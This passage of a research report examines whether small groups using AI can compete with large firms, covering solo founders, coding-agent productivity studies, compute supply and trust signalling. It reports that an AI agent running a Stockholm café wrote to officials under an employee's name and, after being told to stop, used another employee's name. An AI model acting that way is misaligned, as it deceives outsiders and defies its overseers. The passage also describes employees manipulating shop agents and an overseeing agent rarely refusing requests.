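Copying may be another reason. Troy Johnston, who used AI to code an app about credit card benefits and makes around $3,000 a month from it, worries that others can do the same. Claire Vo, whose app for product designers has 100,000 users, said in the Hindustan Times article that her network and credibility in the industry were key. AI doesn't give a newcomer either of these.

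Even $10 million in revenue gives a founder little power as this report defines it, because customers pay only while they want the product. A founder could spend profits on lawyers or lobbyists, but a company can have revenue without making a profit. Broca was losing money on many customers' accounts while he paid for Anthropic's Claude.

### Money from investors

Walker and Shad (2025), in *Solo Founders Report 2025*, used data from Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for start-ups. They found that 36.3% of new American start-ups had a single founder in the first half of 2025, up from 23.7% in 2019. Solo-led companies were 30% of the start-ups founded in 2024, but they received 14.7% of the cash that investors paid for shares in priced rounds that year. If all that cash had gone to start-ups founded in 2024, the average solo-led one would have received about 40% as much as the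 average one with several founders. The true ratio may differ because older companies also raise money, and solo founders may ask for less.

Walker and Shad found that solo founders hire their first employee after a median of 399 days, sooner than the 480 days for teams of founders. So although their data show more people starting companies alone, they don't show more companies running without staff.

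Carey gives a much higher share of solo founders, 63% of the corporations formed through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. Solo Founders, an organization that supports such founders and worked on the Carta report, explains that Stripe counts companies when they incorporate and Carta counts them once they start raising money. Many solo founders may never start raising money. Atlas is also popular with a particular kind of founder, although more than 20% of new Delaware corporations start there, according to Collison (2025) in *Atlas Year*.

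Among Atlas companies formed in 2022 and 2023, solo founders earned more at first, but by month 24 the top decile of multi-founder companies earned 53% more than the top decile of solo ones. The gap remained after Carey accounted for investors' money, so a second founder seems to add something besides access to capital. But among the top 1% of companies without outside investors, the gap was only 5%. All these companies started before today's coding agents existed, so newer solo founders may do better.

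Competition for early backing has become fierce. Julian Weisser's accelerator in San Francisco, which gives solo founders seed money and mentorship in return for shares, had 4,500 applicants for 10 places in its latest round, nearly five times as many as when it opened in May 2025. Some applicants may not be serious, since AI makes applications easier to write, but the accelerator still has to choose ten. Broca raised $30 million as a founder without staff, but nobody has published how many similar founders investors turned down.

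### More code, but no more users

AI has saved the most labour in software, so software is the best place to see what else a small group needs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

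The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. A supervised agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent takes an assignment and returns finished changes. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

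The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing a line of code and publishing a release. The last column of the table applies Demirer and colleagues' model to the autocomplete figures.

| Stage | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from supervised agents | Model's prediction for autocomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 54% |
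| Commits | 36% | 109% | 30% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and deciding what to include. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

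(¾ × A⁻³ + ¼)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives a factor of 1.54 for files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and the later rows follow in the same way. Even with unlimited code, the factor for files would be only 1.59, and releases would rise by only about 9%. In this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that typing code faster could bring.

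Supervised agents did better because they also helped with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for human reviewers. As agents take over more of this work, the gap between code and releases may narrow. The gain in commits among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply when a stronger model came out in November 2025. Many developers in the study adopted their tools before then, so its averages probably understate what current agents can do.

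People often adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which could make any tool look useful. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, far less than the 109% rise for supervised agents. The results on releases are less certain because most developers publish none in a typical period and so dropped out of that comparison.

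After releasing software, developers have to find users. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's store had been shrinking for years, but the number of new apps each month recovered from about 42,000 to 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased. But the new releases on each store attracted no more total use in their first three months than earlier, smaller groups had. The share of Apple's new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

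Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps haven't served small groups of users better, since a larger share of new apps find no audience. But by their own figures, more apps may be finding a small audience while total use stays the same. If 14% of 100,000 new apps got at least ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 when 21% of 50,000 did.

The flat total could mean that the extra apps are bad, or that people have no more time to discover and use apps than before. The study can't distinguish these explanations. AI could eventually fix poor quality by testing and polishing the apps, but it can't give users more time. If time is the limit, attention would be a bottleneck for small groups, because developers would compete for a fixed amount of it, and app stores, search engines and companies with many existing customers would control much of the access. The study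 leaves out software that companies buy or build for themselves, where a few good contacts may matter more than a high rank in an app store.

### What cheap cloud computing did to start-ups

Investors have faced a similar change before. Until 2006, an internet start-up had to buy servers and networking equipment for the customers it hoped to have. That year Amazon began renting out storage and computing power by the hour. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares start-ups in the sectors that benefited most, such as online retail and social networks, with those in other sectors, before and after Amazon launched the service.

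Cheaper tests make riskier ventures worth backing. Suppose a first version of a product costs $1 million to build, and there is a 4% chance it will show that the venture can earn $20 million more than the further investment it needs. The expected gain is $800,000, which is less than the cost, so investors decline. If the first version costs only $500,000, they accept, and an investor with $10 million can try twenty ventures instead of ten.

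The data fit this reasoning. In the sectors that benefited from cloud computing, first funding rounds shrank by 20% on average, and venture capital firms nearly doubled the number of first investments they made each year. They backed younger and less experienced founders and joined fewer of the companies' boards. More of these start-ups failed, but those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20% more in value than comparable companies in other sectors. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf both advise and invest in a venture fund that supplied some of the data.

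Starting a company became cheaper, but growing one did not. Companies that survived at least three years still raised as much in total as before. Follow-on investments didn't increase as much as first investments, so a start-up with a small first investment was less likely than before to get a large second one. If AI has the same effect, more small groups can try their ideas, but they will face the shortage of capital a year or two later.

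AI may go further than the cloud did, because it can also do work that a growing company would otherwise hire people to do. Broca says he has saved millions in software engineers' salaries. But his AI bill grows with every customer, whereas software without AI costs little to supply to another user. His 10,000 customers each bring in about $1,000 a year. At the $420 per agent workday estimated earlier from OpenAI's figures, two and a half days of agent work would use up a customer's payment for the year.

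Ewens and colleagues also found that investment shifted towards fields where a cheap early test reveals a lot, and away from complex technologies, which is less encouraging for groups that need physical assets. Ten people who want to make a hearing aid could lose investors to a same-sized group with an app, even if AI makes the hearing aid cheaper to design.

### Renting computing power or owning it

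No small group can match the largest owners of data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Broca's $30 million would cover about two hours of spending at the plan's average rate.

But using a model takes much less computing power than training a leading one, so a group can rent what it needs or run an open model on its own machines. Suppose a server costs $300,000, lasts four years and takes another $50,000 a year to power and house. Owning it costs $125,000 a year. If renting the same capacity costs $20 an hour, owning is cheaper only for a group that uses the server more than 6,250 hours a year, or 71% of the time. A new company seldom knows whether it will use a server that much. The file-storage company Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until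 2015 and moved them to its own once it was large enough to save money that way, as Ewens and colleagues describe.

A group that rents also risks losing its supplier, as Cursor, an AI coding tool, did in 2026. Cursor gave users access to models from several companies, including OpenAI. In June SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex.

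On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since SpaceX was a direct competitor. According to Shah and Kalia of Reuters, the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

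Cursor could manage without direct access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also reports that users could still reach the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A group that relied entirely on one supplier would have had eleven weeks to rebuild its work around another model. Using several suppliers from the start takes some effort but makes this threat much weaker.

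Cursor also had a powerful buyer, SpaceX, which was already training a new model with it before the purchase closed. This gave Cursor a source of AI that OpenAI couldn't withdraw. In exchange, Cursor's founders gave up their independence. A clause that lets suppliers leave when a company changes owners can also reduce what a small group gets for selling itself, because the buyer may not get everything that made the company valuable.

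Broca ended his dependence on Claude by switching to free open models from China. Nobody can take back a model once he has a copy, but the developers may stop releasing new versions, and his product would then slowly fall behind those of competitors who rent the best models. An open model therefore protects a group better against suddenly losing access than against gradually falling behind.

### Will capital matter more when AI can replace labour?

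Hadshar's point that money is hard to turn into human labour leads to a broader argument about capital. A rich company can't easily tell which applicants are talented, and some of the best people would rather start something of their own. Ten gifted founders with little money can therefore sometimes beat a company with a billion dollars. If AI could do their work equally well, the founders would lose this advantage, and each side would get as much work as it could pay for. At $420 per agent workday, $1 million buys about 2,400 workdays and $1 billion buys about 2.4 million.

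Software start-ups would be among the first affected. Today, Google would have to spend a great deal of its engineers' and managers' time to watch every new software company and copy the profitable ones. If AI did this work, Google could copy them routinely and offer the results to its existing users. Start-ups usually survive by finding customers before a large company catches up, and they would have almost no time left to do so. If AI replaced human labour, people without capital would also find it harder to acquire any, because most people start by selling their labour. Differences in wealth at that point could then last for generations.

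The main reply is that cheap labour also reduces the capital a newcomer needs. If a product that used to cost $20 million to develop now costs $200,000, many more groups can afford it, and a rival's billion dollars may add little once the product is good enough. Large companies can also be too slow and bureaucratic to copy every promising start-up, although a faster company with enough money could copy them. The argument also depends on AI that replaces nearly all labour. Today's AI has different strengths and weaknesses from people, which leaves room for founders with knowledge it lacks.

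Which side is right depends on what the money has to buy. The reply works well for software development, which AI directly makes cheaper, but badly for inputs that AI doesn't make more plentiful, such as users' attention or land with a power connection for a data centre. Groups with the same AI bid up the price of these inputs, as with factory time in the hearing-aid example, and the group with the most capital can pay the most. The evidence from cloud computing fits both sides, since more founders got a first chance but the survivors needed as much capital as before.

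## Experiments on what people with AI can do without a larger team

Most of the company data compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, so part of the difference in their results may come from the people rather than AI. An experiment avoids this by assigning AI at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in talent, ambition and everything else, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from AI. Randomization doesn't show whether the result would hold over a longer period, in another setting or with a newer model.

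Ten people who want to build a hearing aid have to know how one works, judge which suggestions to follow, and assemble it by hand in a workshop with the right tools. AI supplies the knowledge directly. The experiments differ in how much of the rest the organizers provided.

### AI in place of a colleague

The best evidence that AI can replace a colleague comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In workshops held between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI (GPT-4 or GPT-4o). Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which proposals had involved AI rated all 550 from 1 to 10.

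Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher (almost 10%), and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to someone who already had AI improved the score by almost nothing on average.

Even with AI, a second person may help produce an outstanding idea. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8% of those from individuals with AI and 6% of those from individuals without it. The difference between 15% and 8% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

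AI seems to have replaced much of what a colleague from another department contributes. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Among people who seldom developed products in their jobs, those working alone scored 0.32 standard deviations higher with AI than without it, while pairing two of them without AI made almost no difference.

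AI users were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Every participant or pair wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, and participants with AI about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have praised whatever its users proposed, or that people think less critically about ideas they didn't work out themselves. The AI users still had better proposals because their initial ideas were better. The experts rated these proposals more novel but not more feasible.

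Proposals written with AI were also more similar to one another. A small group may therefore gain less than the scores suggest if its competitors use the same model, since a good idea is worth less when they have it too.

Procter & Gamble chose the problems and supplied the data, and the participants had worked there for more than ten years on average. The task ended with a written proposal, so nobody had to build a prototype or get a product into shops. The experiment is good evidence that AI can replace one colleague for a day inside a large company, but it doesn't test whether a small group could do without the company. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and four of the study's eleven authors work for the company.

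### Judging which advice to follow

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya over five months. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4-based assistant that offered business advice, and compared that group's revenues and profits with those of the rest.

The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no detectable effect on average. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally common and had equal revenue, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which would be hard to detect because small businesses' results ordinarily vary so much.

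The weaker and stronger entrepreneurs seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they put into practice. Suppose the assistant suggests that two grocers lower their prices or start selling cold drinks. One lowers her prices and loses money on every sale, while the other buys a fridge and gains customers. Both had the same knowledge, so more of it wouldn't have helped the first grocer.

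The trial can't confirm that better judgement, the obvious explanation, caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the AI at random but not the businesses' earlier success. Successful owners may have had more cash to act on the good advice. In this example, the fridge costs money, while lowering prices costs nothing at first. The trial is strong evidence that AI helped some businesses more than others, but weaker evidence about why.

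If judgement is the reason, the Kenyan trial and the Procter & Gamble experiment both found that people with AI get plenty of suggestions but don't reliably choose the best. In a large organization, other people can object before it acts on a bad suggestion. A small group could pay an adviser to do this, but it would need some judgement to choose one. Models that give bad advice less often would reduce the problem, and both experiments used models that are now more than two years old.

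### Work done by hand

Many projects also require skills that people learn by watching and practising, and can hardly put into words. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with such work, to learn whether it makes potentially dangerous biology easier for untrained people. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and let the other 77 also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

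The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have failed to detect it about two times in three.

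They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that a beginner has a 20% chance of completing without AI, the best estimate with AI is about 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% fits the data. The trial makes a very large effect of these models unlikely, but it doesn't show whether they provide a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

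AI did seem to help people get started. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. On one task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Someone learning to handle delicate material probably gains more from watching another person do it than from reading a description. In the internet group, 55% completed a task that people usually learn from a mentor, which was much better than expected. Beginners can evidently pick up some manual skill from videos within eight weeks.

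Participants also failed for reasons other than a lack of manual skill. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. The AI group asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as the internet group. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did no better. As in Kenya, some participants may have lacked the judgement to use the advice, but the trial can't separate this from a lack of manual skill.

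The organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to find premises, buy machines or persuade a supplier to deliver. A real group would have to do all this before its first attempt, so even a high success rate in the trial wouldn't have shown that beginners could do the whole project on their own. But the trial also kept participants from asking anyone for help, whereas a real group could hire an experienced technician or pay a contract laboratory.

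A group with a lawful project and some money can therefore hire a technician to do the manual work. This is harder for a group with a harmful plan, because the technician may ask what the work is for and refuse to do it. Robots may eventually take over such work.

The models in this trial are also out of date. The rate METR found in January implies that the length of task AI agents can complete grows about sevenfold in a year. Newer models would probably make fewer of the errors that misled participants. They might also give better guidance from photos, though 40% of the AI group never uploaded any. But METR measures work done on a computer, so its trend doesn't show how much more a beginner could now do by hand.

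### Shops run by AI

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put AI agents in charge of whole businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop's results improved. The shop now used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, along with better software for tracking stock and customers, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Because the models and software both changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic attributes much of it to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Large organizations often develop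 such procedures over years, but a small group may be able to get some of them by writing better instructions.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. It was supposed to stop the first agent from giving too much away, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the result fits the argument by Imas and colleagues that copies of one model share the same weaknesses.

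In these trials, unlike in the randomized experiments, some people worked against the AI. One employee offered the shop a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to accept until another employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, one employee suggested a name, and a second convinced the shopkeeping agent, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. The agent announced that the employee who had suggested the name was the new chief executive, and the organizers had to step in. In a similar trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters got the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. An agent that can run a shop for honest customers may therefore do badly in a dispute or a negotiation, where the other side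 gains from misleading it.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Less than two weeks later, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the agent had made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, and that the founders thought the shop was unlikely to make a profit within three months. The company also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had sales of more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

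People still did part of the work in every trial:

| Trial | What the AI agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office shops, 2025 | found suppliers, set prices, dealt with customers | approved purchases, delivered goods, stocked shelves, corrected the agents |
| San Francisco shop, 2026 | hired staff, chose stock, set prices | greeted customers, restocked shelves |
| Stockholm café, 2026 | hired staff, ordered supplies, applied for permits | made and served coffee |

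The San Francisco agent hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026). The company therefore supplied the legal standing and bore the risk that sales wouldn't cover their wages.

The café's agent had more trouble with officials. A post by Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026), says the agent obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification. The police sent back its first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a person. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it used another employee's name.

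Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager, so the trials don't show how much the AI cost or saved. Andon Labs says it set up the café to find out how AI agents fail, not to make money. Some of the revenue may also come from novelty. The San Francisco agent wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that some customers visit out of curiosity about the AI.

The division of labour is still informative, because the agents replaced the manager but not the shop assistants. If each shop needs two assistants, the owner of ten shops could do without ten managers but would still have to employ about twenty people, any of whom could quit.

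## Field studies of trust when persuasive text is cheap

Shop assistants take a job only if they believe the owner will pay them, and suppliers and lenders must believe much the same. A new group usually tries to win this trust in writing, with a job advertisement, a pitch or an application. With AI, producing such writing takes the group almost no work, but this also changes what readers conclude from a well-written text.

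### What a good letter used to prove

*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) explains how a job applicant can use a costly signal to convince an employer of something the employer can't check. A costly signal is an act that people find credible because it would take too much money or effort to fake. Spence's example was education, but the same reasoning applies to letters.

Suppose an able web designer's work is worth $200 to an employer and a less able designer's is worth $100. Half of the applicants are able, but employers can't tell which ones. Competition makes employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. A letter tailored to the job costs the able designer $40 of her time, because she quickly understands what the employer needs. An equally good letter costs the less able designer $120 of her time.

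| | Able designer | Less able designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI, with a good letter | $200 − $40 = $160 | $200 − $120 = $80 |
| Before AI, without one | $100 | $100 |
| With AI, at the old pay | $200 − $1 = $199 | $200 − $1 = $199 |
| With AI, after employers adjust | $150 − $1 = $149 | $150 − $1 = $149 |

Before AI, only the able designer gains by writing a good letter, so employers are right to pay $200 to anyone who sends one. AI then cuts the cost of a letter to $1 for both designers, and the less able one starts sending letters too. Employers learn that only half of the people who send good letters are able, so they lower their offer to the average, $150. Both designers keep writing because employers would take a missing letter as a bad sign. The able designer ends up $11 worse off and the less able one $49 better off, while employers still pay $150 on average.

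Even an AI that only halved both costs would have this effect, since the less able designer would spend $60 to raise her pay by $100. Employers could then restore the old costs by asking for a letter twice as long, but a longer letter doesn't help when writing costs almost nothing.

### Millions of applications for coding jobs

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect in the internal records of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short digital jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal.

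The site's click records show that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants took an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. To measure the text itself, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each proposal a score out of 18, based on nine questions such as whether the writer had understood the goal of the job. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same person got no points on those five.

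Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. The same person's proposals scored higher when she spent more time on them, and applicants with higher scores more often finished the job with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it scored an average of 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and applicants who spent longer on them scored slightly lower. By spring 2024, a high score no longer predicted that the job would be finished well, and a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15.

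Over the same period, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation score rose from $28 to $46. The site calculates this score mainly from past work, which newcomers lack. Employers may have relied on it partly to save time, because the average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63. But it was a poor substitute for the proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else they recorded about applicants, including reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

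AI also changed how people code and what work employers post, so Galdin and Silbert used a model to isolate the effect of losing the signal. They modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if writing took no effort and proposals revealed nothing about workers. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they couldn't easily win jobs by bidding less. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for hiring less able workers.

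The timing is good evidence that AI weakened the signal, since employers began to give proposals less weight soon after ChatGPT appeared and still less after the site added its tool. The simulated hiring figures are less certain. They depend on a model in which the signal is lost completely, although some of its value remained in 2024, and in which employers can't find new ways to judge applicants. Galdin and Silbert also acknowledge that research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in a similar setting contradicts the signalling account, because it found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increased hiring.

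One market for small coding jobs can show that employers stop relying on a signal within about two years and give more weight to reputation, but not how much trust a new group loses with a bank or a regulator. Almost all the employers and applicants on Freelancer.com were strangers, and few employers would investigate someone for a $150 job. A bank considering a $6 million loan for hearing-aid tooling would visit the group and read its accounts, so it loses less when a good letter stops being informative.

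### Persuading people who are already listening

Text can still change readers' minds when it no longer proves anything about its writer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again.

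The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, got paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. AI seems to have won by writing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

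AI also affected donations in the last experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. It raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. A small group can therefore probably do without expert persuaders in text conversations, although a company that rents out AI can decide which positions its models will argue for.

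The researchers paid these participants to read and reply, but a new group first has to get people to open its messages. If the group shifts 1,000 people by 13 points each and a newspaper shifts a million readers by one point each, the newspaper's total effect is about 77 times as large. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, and that platforms control access to users through identity checks.

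The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A group that wants lasting influence therefore has to reach the same people repeatedly, which is easier for an organization with subscribers or members.

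These results are compatible with those from Freelancer.com, where better text lost much of its value. An employer reads a proposal to learn about the writer, while a participant in a policy debate can respond to the argument regardless of who makes it. The hearing-aid makers could use AI to convince a clinic that its patients need better devices, but the clinic would still look at the group's record to judge whether it will be there to repair them in three years. Winning an argument about a policy also doesn't give the group the legitimacy to decide it.

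### A cap, a lost reward and a sponsor

Institutions that receive large amounts of easily produced text can limit how much each person sends. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, now accepts at most six applications per lead investigator per calendar year. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* dates the rule from the 25 September 2025 deadline and adds that the NIH won't consider applications that AI has substantially developed. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that many applications from one person could strain its reviewers, although few investigators averaged more than six a year. The notice, which FR Tracker reprints, also cites evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40.

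The cap makes the number of qualified people matter again. An institute with 20 lead investigators can submit up to 120 applications a year, while one researcher can submit only six, however good her AI is. The cap also keeps newcomers from making up for low odds with more attempts. If a well-known researcher has a 30% chance with each application and an unknown one has 10%, six applications give the first an 88% chance of at least one grant and the second 47%. The unknown researcher would need 20 applications to reach 88%. But without a cap, her rivals could also send 20, and reviewers would have less time to notice a good idea from someone they don't know.

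The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. Since 2019, they had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. LWN reports that he first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day.

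AI may not explain all of this. Stenberg suspects that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws, and similar projects that pay rewards, such as Ruby and Node, saw no comparable rise in reports. AI can also help people find real flaws. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish report that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted bug reports.

Some people had suggested charging a fee for each report, which could restore the difference in costs that Spence's model requires. The average reward was about $1,150. A careful researcher who is right half of the time would expect about $575 per report, and someone who forwards AI output and is right one time in 50 would expect $23. A $50 fee would deter only the second. Stenberg rejected the idea, partly because fees are a burden to collect internationally and would keep out some people with real findings. A fee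 would be hardest on people with little money and would barely affect a well-funded company.

Other projects now ask for a sponsor. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which nobody may contribute to a project until a trusted person has vouched for them. Willison quotes Hashimoto as saying that each project decides whom to vouch for and how. Projects can also share their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, so one sponsor's approval may let a contributor into many projects. This helps people who already know a trusted member. A stranger with excellent code has to compete for a member's attention with many other strangers who are using AI.

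### Reputation as a bond

A track record reassures people because its owner could lose it. The supplier in Kreps's account stays honest to keep getting work. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) explains why a firm might also spend heavily on its brand name.

Suppose the hearing-aid makers sell 1,000 devices a year, each for $30 more than the price that covers costs and a normal profit. At a 10% interest rate, that extra $30,000 a year is worth $300,000 today, three times the one-time gain of $100,000 they could make by using poor parts until customers noticed.

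Customers can't easily see how much the group earns from honesty, but they can see what it has spent on signs and advertising. If it has spent $300,000 on these, it can't resell them and needs many years of honest sales to get the money back. Klein and Leffler treat such spending as a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

A $50,000 website used to be a small bond of this kind. Now that a swindler can get a convincing one for very little money, a new group has to risk something else, and that usually takes capital. An established company can rely on its existing reputation. If it starts selling hearing aids and they are bad, its other products may lose sales too, and customers know this.

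### How a newcomer can still win trust

A group without a track record can use someone else's reputation. The hearing-aid makers could pay a respected laboratory to test their device or sell it through a known chain of clinics. But a sponsor that wants to protect its reputation will refuse weak products and may charge a lot to endorse good ones. If it endorses anyone who pays, customers learn to ignore its endorsements, which become as uninformative as the designers' letters.

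The group can also prove quality directly. Stenberg's developers don't spend time on a code contribution until it has passed about 200 automated checks, and by January 2026 they had not seen the same flood in code contributions. A stranger's code can pass those checks as easily as a friend's. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could make more use of short trial hires. Both methods work when quality shows quickly. A clinic can measure a hearing aid's sound in an afternoon, but it can't test in advance whether the maker will honour a five-year warranty.

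A money-back guarantee is a signal that AI doesn't make cheaper to fake. If customers return 2% of good devices and 40% of bad ones, offering full refunds on a $1,000 device costs an honest maker an average of $20 per sale and a dishonest one $400. But customers have to believe that the group will have the money to pay refunds, so it may need to deposit some with a bank or an insurer.

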